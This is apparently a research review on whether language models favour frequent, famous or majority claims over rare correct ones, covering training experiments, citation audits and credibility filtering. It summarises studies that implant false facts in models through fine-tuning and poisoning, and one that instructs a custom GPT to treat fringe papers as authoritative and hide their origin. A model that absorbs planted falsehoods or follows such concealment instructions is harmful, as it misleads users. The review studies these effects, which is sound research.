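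Krestnikov varied the structure of the errors. In one corpus they were random, so a problem could go wrong in about a dozen ways on average. The expression 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another corpus, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. One such rule was to expand a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent.

The score was the correct solution's share of the probability, counting every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

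share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

Earlier studies usually compared the correct solution with a single wrong one, which is misleading. If half the solutions in the data are correct and the wrong ones take N equally common forms, a model that matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 1/2 and each wrong one 1/(2N). The correct solution then ranks higher in every comparison, even though the model doesn't favour correctness. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors ranked the correct solution first in 87 percent of such pairs but gave it only 59.0 percent of the probability. That is above the 50 percent expected from matching frequencies, so correctness did help a little. Smaller models showed no such advantage on this corpus, though the measure tends to understate it for them.

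The correct solution had no advantage over one that followed a coherent false rule. Its share was 48.8 percent at 86 million parameters, or 49.3 percent when both solutions were equally long.

Krestnikov then trained larger models on a bigger set of problems and tested them on new problems. These runs included a third kind of error, in which the wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount, so a model could learn the pattern.

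| Errors in the training text | Correct share, 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from a digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The correct solution was still about twice as probable as the specific wrong answer that fit the false pattern, so the shares below 50 percent may only mean that the models were less certain overall, not that they favoured the false pattern.

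An established scientific error is usually coherent in this sense. Textbooks, lectures and exam answers that treat the continents as fixed agree with one another, so a model that has learned from some of them can predict the rest. If Krestnikov's results carry over to such errors, which claim a model favors depends on how often each appears in its data, not on which is correct. When coherent errors made up 60 percent of the solutions, Krestnikov's smallest models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. When they made up 80 percent, the models did so in 90 percent of pairs.

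Errors that differ from one another are much less likely to displace a rare correct claim. If each of the 95 documents in the earlier example gave a different wrong answer, each of those answers would have a probability of 1 percent, and the correct one would be the most probable at 5 percent. When Krestnikov's models were trained on four random errors for every correct solution, they gave the correct solutions 36 percent of the probability, or 31 percent when all the solutions were equally long, compared with the 20 percent that frequency matching would give. A rare correct claim may therefore be more probable than any of thousands of unrelated mistakes but less probable than one widely repeated textbook account. An established view that is right benefits in the same way, because its critics often contradict one another.

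The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since withdrawn. The first version, from March 2026, argued that training favours whichever account is easier to compress, so a complicated false theory would lose to a simple true one. This would have helped new theories that simplify a field. But when Krestnikov made a false rule more complicated by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, the correct share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent respectively, so the more complicated false rules did no worse than the simplest one. The 55.6 percent is also an exception to the main result, since the error there was a single consistent rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

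A model might favor a correct claim more often when the false alternative contradicts other parts of the corpus. When Krestnikov added cross-checks between different types of task, models with 86 million parameters ranked the correct solution first in 60.5 percent of pairs, up from 51.4 percent without them. A false theory that conflicts with many observations could be at a similar disadvantage. But this test used only the less reliable pairwise measure.

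These models are all far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. In one test on ordinary prose, Krestnikov trained models on a mix of normal Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. The models ranked the true version first in 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they didn't favour it in this test either.

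### Few documents and no rival

Many novel or under-cited claims have no competitor, because nobody has contradicted them in writing. Whether a model learns such a claim then depends on how many documents support it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence. It compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training text. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. The counts are too high, since only about 60 percent of the documents in a hand-checked sample were actually relevant.

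People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, so questions about obscure facts are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also tested cause and effect directly. They deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30 percent of the corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had had few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly either.

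A claim with five documents would therefore be at a disadvantage even if nobody disputed it. Collecting text from more places may not help much. The number of relevant documents per question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between five training corpora, so a fact that is rare in one is likely to be rare in the others. Search helped more. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search along with each question, the models no longer did especially badly on rare facts. This works only if a relevant document is still available and the search finds it.

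These models are now several years old, but frequency still affects newer ones. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that further trained existing models, varying only how often each of two competing candidates appeared. In all nine runs, a candidate did better when it appeared more often. The average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so the 5-against-95 calculation can predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

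### Learning which sources to rely on

A model can also learn to treat sources differently without being told to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people, for instance "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, each standing for a source. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data agreed with the first source and contradicted the second. If the first source identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers would describe xyz as a queen.

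The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, this time without any questions or answers to check them against. When they tested it on the new aliases, it made more use of statements from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but consistent, and it was larger in larger models.

A variation on this experiment gives more reason to worry about correct claims from unpopular sources. The researchers made the reliable source right only 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one wrong only 95 percent of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the answers in the training data showed which statements were true. However, the experiments used artificial data, and the effect was weak in a small model trained from scratch. In one test, the model did better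 with a source it had never seen than with the reliable one, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

Later work found similar behaviour with more natural cues. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting versions, which were written in different styles and appeared equally often. If style made no difference, a model would favour each version 50 percent of the time. LLaMA2-7B favoured details from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text 63.9 percent of the time, and over those from social media posts 60.7 percent of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5 percent of the time. In another family of models, the advantage of newspaper style grew with model size.

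Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models learn these preferences because formal text agrees more often with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, most of the other text supported the first group's version. After training, the model also favoured the first group's version for people no other text described. When the two groups had equal support, it favoured neither.

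So a kind of consensus signal can develop during training even if the curator doesn't apply one. A source that often contradicts the majority may lose influence on other subjects too, including those where it is right. Dropping credibility weights would not remove this effect, and adding them would penalize the same sources twice. (Training with explicit source labels, one of the corrections discussed later, makes deliberate use of the same ability.)

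### Adding a claim after pre-training

If a claim was rare in pre-training, developers can make it more common by training the model further on documents about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, one at a time, in *Believe It or Not*. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Llama 3.3 70B then used most of the claims in practical tasks. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it used that temperature when writing software for an oven. It usually kept to the claims when another model argued against them over several turns.

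The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues tested only false claims. A correct claim would presumably be just as easy to teach if it fitted with what else the model had learned, and similarly hard to teach if it contradicted something basic.

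The method's success also shows how models can learn false claims. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on up to 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared them with models trained on the true versions. When tested directly, the models trained on false statements favoured the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases.

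Decisions that depended on the false fact changed much less. Tian and Rizoiu set up a game in which a fixed program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was one of four named cities. Training on the false fact raised the share of games in which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Testing only whether a model states a claim when asked may therefore greatly overstate how far that claim, true or false, has spread into the rest of the model's answers.

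The same study included an experiment that resembles a scientific correction. After replacing true statements with false ones, Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on the true statements again. It then favoured the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right city in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly worse than chance. Models given the same final training but no false statements beforehand reached 88.4 percent. A model that first learned an established error might similarly give the corrected answer when asked and still fail at tasks that depend on it. But accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and the evidence is limited to three runs of one model.

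Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on 100 passages based on the posts, less than 2 percent of the additional training text, the arson claim appeared in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. A search for the figure 183 would have missed more than half of those 15 answers. A claim that is rare in the corpus as a whole can have a large effect if it makes up most of the recent text on its subject.

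### Documents in the prompt

A model that didn't learn a rare correct claim in training can still use it if a document in the prompt states it. But if the documents in the prompt disagree, the model has to choose between them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 openly available models make that choice. They wrote pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, attributed each fact to an invented source, and asked the models multiple-choice questions. The two facts in each pair were equally plausible, so only the sources gave a model reason to prefer one.

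Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts. Government agencies generally ranked above newspapers. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so popularity affected their answers even without a curator's intervention.

Repetition outweighed these preferences. When the prompt contained a government agency's version once and a social media account's version twice, all the models favoured the social media version, even though both copies came from the same account. On average, the second copy shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points. When a single copy named two accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government version. Copied press releases among search results could therefore outweigh a single correct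 paper from a more respected source.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they combined fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility, which reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79.2 percent. Their tests used short tables and did not let the models reason step by step, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

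Instructions can also make a model follow documents that nearly all specialists reject. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two custom versions of ChatGPT, both based on GPT-5.1, without any retraining. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive known for unorthodox physics. One version got papers on gravitational waves, and the other got papers on the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The instructions told the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

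Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the custom version averaged 1.4. When asked whether the fine structure constant could be derived from the best way of packing objects together, standard ChatGPT said there was no theoretical basis for this and scored 7 and 8. The custom version said yes and scored 0 from both physicists. The non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

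Collins and colleagues did not test the papers without the instructions, so their results don't show how much influence ten fringe papers would have if a search simply returned them. In that case, a model would probably be more open about where the claims came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts in the prompts of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Slocum and colleagues found that, when challenged, models often abandoned claims supplied only in a prompt but usually kept those added by training.

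A model that readily accepts documents in its prompt will accept a correct paper that contradicts the textbooks, but it will also accept a viXra paper that contradicts them. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts with no right answer, and Collins and colleagues used only fringe papers, so neither study can show whether models distinguish correct papers from fringe ones. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the choice of authority unresolved and proposes a more informative test. Researchers would ask the same question with a verified update in the prompt, then with a plausible false one, and then with too little evidence to decide. They would count how often the model changed its answer when it should have and when it should not have.

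## Do current models favour famous work and majority views?

When a model names papers from memory, it favours famous ones more strongly than scientists do in their own reference lists. Some of this preference remains when researchers hide every obvious sign of fame. There is less evidence on whether models favour majority views, and a striking result from 2026 suggests that they don't. The published audits also don't cover the newest models. Many tested systems from GPT-4o's generation, and the most recent audit includes nothing newer than models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

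### References from memory

The simplest audit is to ask a model for references without letting it search, then look up how often other papers cite them. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers, and asked for as many references as each paper had. Of roughly 275,000 suggestions, 116,939 matched a record in a large bibliographic database. About 90 percent of these real references were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and more than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent. The papers' own references also favoured famous work, as cumulative advantage would predict, but the share from the top 1 percent was less than half as large.

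Part of the gap comes from what a model can remember. If GPT-4o garbles the title of an obscure paper, the reference matches nothing and isn't counted. An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), shows this happening. The team removed the citations from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. GPT-4 was most likely to invent a reference where the original citation was to a little-known paper. The suggested papers that did exist had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. This difference remained after the team accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors, and it also appeared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

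Failures of memory don't fully explain the bias towards highly cited work. In the larger study, Algaba and colleagues took the papers GPT-4o suggested that actually exist and compared them with an equal number of each paper's most cited references. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. They were also about as close to the paper's subject as the authors' references, and less likely to be the authors' earlier work. A researcher who received such a list would probably find it sensible, and might not notice which papers were missing.

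Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, extended this kind of audit to ten models from seven developers, with about a hundred topics in four fields. The median citation count of the references that Naser could confirm ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, against field medians that Naser puts at 50 to 100. The prompts could explain some of this large gap, because they asked for "the most important and influential papers" or the most significant recent advances, and a model that followed those instructions would list highly cited work. Naser also gives no source for the field medians, and the totals seem to include papers that the models picked from lists in the prompt. The comparison with what authors actually cited is better evidence, even though it covers fewer models.

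Methods that reduce invented references may also exclude under-cited work. In Naser's study, titles named by only one model matched a real publication 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for titles named by three or more. Naser therefore recommends keeping the references that several models agree on. This consensus filter would remove most inventions, but it would also remove real papers that only one model names. The two models that invented the fewest references, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, also named the most heavily cited papers. The study's ten models are too few to establish a rule, but training a model to name only references it is likely to get right may make its reading lists more conventional.

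### Choosing papers without signs of status

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a model would choose if it knew all the candidates equally well, which an audit of memory can't show. They put the candidates in the prompt, drawing on 120 real papers about knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both classics and unknown work. Every prompt contained a random panel of 30 papers with real titles and abstracts, invented authors, random years, and no journal names or citation counts.

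Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short literature reviews or position pieces, citing at most ten papers from the panel. The limit was essential because, in trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no preference that the team could distinguish from chance.

With the limit, a model that chose at random would cite a paper in a third of the panels where it appeared. Each paper appeared in about 30 panels, so it would receive about ten citations. By luck, the twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the set, would collect 15.6 percent of all citations. In the experiment, the top twelve collected between 23.3 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. Under random choice, the probability that a paper appearing 30 times would never be cited is (2/3)³⁰, or about 1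 in 190,000.

The models largely agreed on which papers to favour. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper, then correlated the results between models. The average correlation was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company, only a little higher than the 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies.

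This limits what a user can gain by consulting several models. The team measured how much more the reference lists overlapped than random lists would. Mixing all eleven models equally left 72 percent of this excess overlap. The best mixture left about 55 percent, and the least repetitive model alone left about 60 percent, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the most repetitive models.

To test whether some papers were simply more relevant, so that any competent reader would have picked them, the team gave 53 of the same panels to eight specialists. The specialists' top twelve papers received 18.9 percent of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7 percent expected by chance for that number of panels. The models' figures on those panels were 24.5 to 31.9 percent. The specialists only had to list papers, but writing prose didn't cause the difference, because the models concentrated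 their choices just as much when they only listed papers.

The human comparison is limited because one person completed 41 of the 53 panels, so the pooled choices mostly reflect a single reader. The choices were also so close to random that one half did not predict the other. That could mean the papers were about equally suitable, or that the specialists had little reason to choose carefully. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any stable preference among the specialists was at most 7.5 percent as strong as the average model's. But specialists writing real reviews under their own names might well have stronger preferences.

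### Why hiding citation counts does not help

Hiding the counts doesn't remove the preference, because the preference depends on what the papers are about. The team moved every title and abstract to another record, keeping that record's invented author, year and place in the panels. GPT-5 mini's preferences moved almost entirely with the text. In another test, other models reworded all 120 titles and abstracts. For the four sets that changed the wording thoroughly but kept the meaning, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00.

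Content accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how often GPT-5 mini cited different papers. The invented names and years accounted for about 5 percent, mostly because of the surnames, although these were random and carried no information about the paper. As a group, the models tended to cite papers on core methods and theory more often than papers on applications. For example, they cited a paper on imitating a larger model's internal features more often than one on detecting objects in three dimensions.

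Two explanations fit these results. The models may have learned the field's consensus from the many papers and web pages that discuss core methods. They could then infer from an abstract, without a citation count, how much attention such work usually gets. Alternatively, the models may all favour abstracts that sound general enough to cite in almost any review. Rewording the abstracts can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model could still recognise a paper, or the type of paper, from its ideas.

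In a further experiment, eight of the models repeated the task over eleven more rounds. Each round added 120 model-written papers to the pool, until only one paper in twelve was real. Each model still concentrated its citations, even among the model-written papers alone, where the top tenth received a share of citations 1.7 to 11.2 percentage points higher than chance would give. But the models agreed much less about the model-written papers, where the correlation between their preferences was 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers.

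A shared taste in abstracts should also apply to papers that nobody has seen before, so the drop leans slightly towards an absorbed consensus. However, the model-written papers may have lacked the differences in subject that the taste responds to. The models also cited the remaining real papers more often as these became rare, in 63 percent of their appearances by the end, compared with 33 percent at the start. (Being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear again, so this was not the kind of feedback loop discussed later.)

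The experiment covers one narrow field, and Alemohammad and colleagues did not select papers that contradicted one another. It therefore shows that models direct attention to the same kinds of work, not that they favour the majority view in a dispute. In such a test, a heterodox paper about a core method might do better than an uncontroversial paper about an application.

### Prestige in model peer review

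Howell, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of status directly in *Prestige over merit* (2026). They had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and attached 40 invented names and four real universities to the same texts. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige. Two less famous public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, represented low prestige.

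Across some 400,000 responses, a low-prestige university reduced the quality score by about 1 percent when the model acted as editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the reviewer's rate of recommended rejection from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Showing any author had a larger effect than the choice of university, lowering that rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with an anonymous paper. The university's effect was somewhat larger for women. Relative to men's, their rate of recommended rejection was 1.6 points higher at less famous universities than at famous ones.

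These effects are far smaller than the 42-point gap between a Nobel laureate and a novice that Huber and colleagues found with human reviewers, but the tests were very different. Howell and colleagues used no famous names. They also did not give the same articles to human reviewers, so their experiment can't show whether the model was more or less biased than people. A penalty of 1 percent would matter mainly for borderline papers, but a leading journal had already accepted all ten articles, so few were close to rejection.

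Hiding authors' names may not stop a model from identifying them. During preparation, GPT-4o mini identified who had written six of the ten articles. The journal had published them after the model's training data ended, but preprints and news coverage had circulated earlier. The model stopped recognising the articles only after the team altered their titles and abstracts. The models in the knowledge-distillation experiment could likewise have recognised some papers despite their invented authors, since those papers had been public for years.

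### What models propose and assert

To see whether models favour majority views, it is more useful to look at what they propose and assert than at what they cite. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, without the preprints' hypotheses, and asked them to propose their own. They invited the preprints' authors to rate the results, and 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

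The team also counted null hypotheses, claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The paper's abstract says that no model proposes these spontaneously, but the detailed results show only that every model proposed them less often than the human authors, who did so infrequently themselves. Even systems that could search the web rarely suggested one.

Models propose few null hypotheses, which matters because many heterodox claims are null hypotheses, such as the claim that a standard treatment does not work. Bao and colleagues suggest this happens because journals publish few null results, so the training data contain little of this kind of reasoning. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may teach them that users want ideas that could produce positive results.

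The models that answered directly tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. When the scientists rated whether they would pursue an idea, its probability of being true counted for about two and a half times as much as its novelty, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could make it more conventional, even if the pre-training corpus were balanced.

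To measure how varied models' factual claims are, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent of the total and the others 10 percent each, D is about 2.6, so the answers are about as varied as if the model had 2.6 equally common claims. To compare models fairly, the team also adjusted for how completely each sample covered what the model might say.

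Variety rose over time in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 2,621, but the top 40 pages of a Google search scored at least 3,110. Supplying search results to the models raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Large models scored about 400 points lower than small ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same answers.

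None of this directly shows how models treat correct minority claims. The measure counts false claims the same as true ones, so some of the small models' extra variety may be mistakes. A model could also score well by supporting the majority view with many different details. But the trend is evidence against the idea that each generation of models is more uniform than the last.

The same study found one imbalance that reflects which language has the most text. It compared models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers matched a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles, and for none did they match a significantly wider range from the local-language articles. A fact that is common knowledge in one language can be rare in a corpus written mostly in another.

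### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted an assumption that much of complexity theory had relied on. Complexity theory studies how much computation different problems require, and one of its central problems is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three of n true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether any combination of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found algorithms that lowered the base from 2 to about 1.3, but the number of steps still grew exponentially.

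The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm for the problem needs at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case. Nobody had proved it, but many papers assumed it to show that other problems are hard.

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The o(n) in the title is an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so the number of steps eventually falls below cⁿ for every c greater than 1. Such an algorithm refutes the exponential time hypothesis. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis by its own AI. It included a proof checked by the program Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. The many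 results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but it remains open whether 3-SAT has an algorithm fast enough to settle P versus NP.

These models had presumably learned from a literature that mostly took the hypothesis for granted, and they still found the algorithm that refuted it. So a model trained on a skewed literature can still reach a correct result that contradicts it. This is compatible with the evidence that models tend to match the frequencies in their training text, because finding a proof is a different task from stating the most common view. A model asked in September 2026 whether the hypothesis was true might well have answered that most experts believed it.

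A reliable check can make up for a model's strong bias against an idea, provided the model ever produces it. Suppose that only one attempt in a thousand pursues the unpopular idea and succeeds. A user who asks once will almost certainly get something else. But over 5,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent, and a proof checker can pick out an attempt that works. These numbers are invented, and neither company necessarily worked this way.

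In medicine and the social sciences, no program can verify the answer. If a model proposed a correct but unpopular cause of a disease, confirming it would require new experiments or trials, and until then the proposal would look much like the wrong ones. The refutation therefore supports optimism mainly about mathematics and other subjects where a program can check the answer.

This is a favourable case even within mathematics. Complexity theorists called the claim a hypothesis and knew they had no proof, so a model trained on their papers learned that the question was open, whereas textbooks present established errors as facts. It is also a single success, and we don't know how many other widely held conjectures models have tried and failed to refute. Still, AI has been producing mathematics rapidly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*,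 wrote in November that every time he gives his talk on the subject, he has to add the big theorems that AI has proved since the last one.

### How much of this comes from data curation?

None of these audits compared models that differed only in their training data, so they can't measure the effect of curation. Explicit citation weighting probably doesn't cause the preference for famous papers, since published recipes for pre-training data rarely include it. The preference can arise without it, because even a corpus that contained every scientific paper once would mention a famous paper in thousands of reference lists and an obscure one in a handful. Kandpal and colleagues showed, by deleting documents and retraining a model, that such differences in frequency affect what a model can recall.

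The link between citations and memory can be weak, though. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested how well 17 openly available models recognised the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between a paper's score and its later citations was only 0.15. It was higher for the 2024 papers (0.19) than for the 2023 papers (0.06), even though the older papers had had more time to collect citations before the models were trained. This suggests that recognition depended more on other kinds of attention, such as online discussion, than on citations themselves. The link may be stronger for classics with decades of citations.

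The clearest sign of what the training data contained is that models favour papers that are free to read. In Naser's audit, between 77 and 92 percent of each model's confirmed references were free, against about 50 to 55 percent of the literature as a whole. The models also invented 50.1 percent of their references in structural engineering, where most papers appear in subscription journals, compared with 26.6 percent in research on language and AI, where most are free online. Free papers may have other advantages, but the likely reason for both results is that developers could collect them more easily. Such selection depends on paywalls and licences rather than on anyone's judgement of credibility.

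Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic favoured much the same papers on knowledge distillation, although the companies prepare their data separately, so a quirk of one company's filter can't explain the preference. Similar filters at all three companies could explain it, but so could the scientific literature they share or the similar later training they give their models. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas, and the preference disappeared when models could cite as many papers as they liked, which shows that later training and the task itself also matter.

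A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train two models on the same documents, repeat highly cited papers in only one corpus, and have both models choose from the same random panels. Any difference in their choices would be the effect of the citation weight. Without such a test, the audits mostly measure a bias that exists before anyone weights training data by citations, and adding such weights would probably increase it.

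## How many correct claims would a credibility filter lose?

Audits of finished models can't isolate the effect of credibility weighting, but a simple calculation can give a rough idea of its size. It needs three inputs: the share of heterodox claims that are correct, the share of those correct claims that a filter keeps, and the share of the wrong ones that it keeps. Nobody has measured any of these directly. On plausible assumptions, a strict filter removes most of the correct heterodox claims and many more wrong ones. That difference is mostly because correct heterodox claims are rare, so a filter that dropped documents at random would also remove many more wrong claims than correct ones.

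### The main case

Let p be the share of heterodox claims that are correct, and let rT and rF be the retention rates of correct and wrong claims. After filtering, the correct share is

p·rT / (p·rT + (1 − p)·rF)

Suppose there are 10,000 heterodox claims, each in a single document, and 2 percent of them are correct. That makes 200 correct claims and 9,800 wrong ones. A filter that keeps 20 percent of the correct claims and 5 percent of the wrong ones leaves 40 correct and 490 wrong. The share of claims that are correct rises from 2 percent to 7.5 percent (40 of 530). The filter loses 160 correct claims and removes 9,310 wrong ones, or about 58 wrong claims for each correct one lost.

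The number of errors a filter removes is a poor measure of its quality, because a filter with no information can also remove many. If rT and rF are both 5 percent, the filter keeps 10 correct claims and 490 wrong ones, so the correct share stays at 2 percent. It loses 190 correct claims, yet it removes 49 wrong claims for each one lost because there were 49 times as many wrong claims before filtering. The likelihood ratio, rT/rF, is more useful because filtering multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by that amount. In the main case the ratio is 4, so odds of 1 to 49 become 4 to 49.

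| Input | Main case | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2% | Assumed; rates in the related samples described below run from 0 to 40% |
| rT | 20% | Assumed |
| rF | 5% | Assumed |
| rT/rF | 4 | Follows from the two assumptions above; measurements on other material suggest 1 to 2 |
| Citation delay of highly novel papers | 3 to 7 years | Measured; used below for the effect of age |

### What retention rates are realistic?

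A likelihood ratio of 4 is optimistic for the signals that developers use now. Gururangan and colleagues' test of the GPT-3 filter on news outlets suggested a ratio near 1. Specialists betting on replications did better. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) gives the combined record of prediction markets on 103 published findings. Bettors expected 72 findings to replicate, and 47 did. They expected the other 31 to fail, and 28 did. A filter that kept only the findings they expected to replicate would have kept 47 of the 50 that did (94 percent) and 25 of the 53 that did not (47 percent), a likelihood ratio of 2.

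The markets favoured 70 percent of the findings, while the filter in the main case keeps about 5 percent of claims, so a stricter cutoff might have raised the ratio. But the markets judged only published findings and would probably do worse on heterodox claims. If the ratio were 2 (rT = 10 percent, rF = 5 percent), the filter in the main case would lose 180 correct claims and raise the correct share to only 3.9 percent.

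Citations could be an even worse signal, because controversy attracts them. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) compared papers that had drawn a formal published criticism with papers that had not, and found that the criticised papers were highly cited. Some famous challenges were wrong, including cold fusion and the "memory" of water. A citation signal would keep famous heterodox claims whether they were correct or wrong, which raises both rT and rF. If it kept wrong claims at twice the rate of correct ones, say 10 percent against 5, the correct share would fall from 2 percent to 1.

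Peer review might be a fairer filter, but there is little evidence on this. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) classified 689 papers on COVID-19 by whether they supported contrarian or mainstream positions, and tested whether a paper's position affected its odds of passing review. The estimated difference in odds was about 18 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. Few of the papers were contrarian, so the test could have missed a real penalty. The study also didn't examine whether reviewers accepted correct contrarian papers more often than wrong ones.

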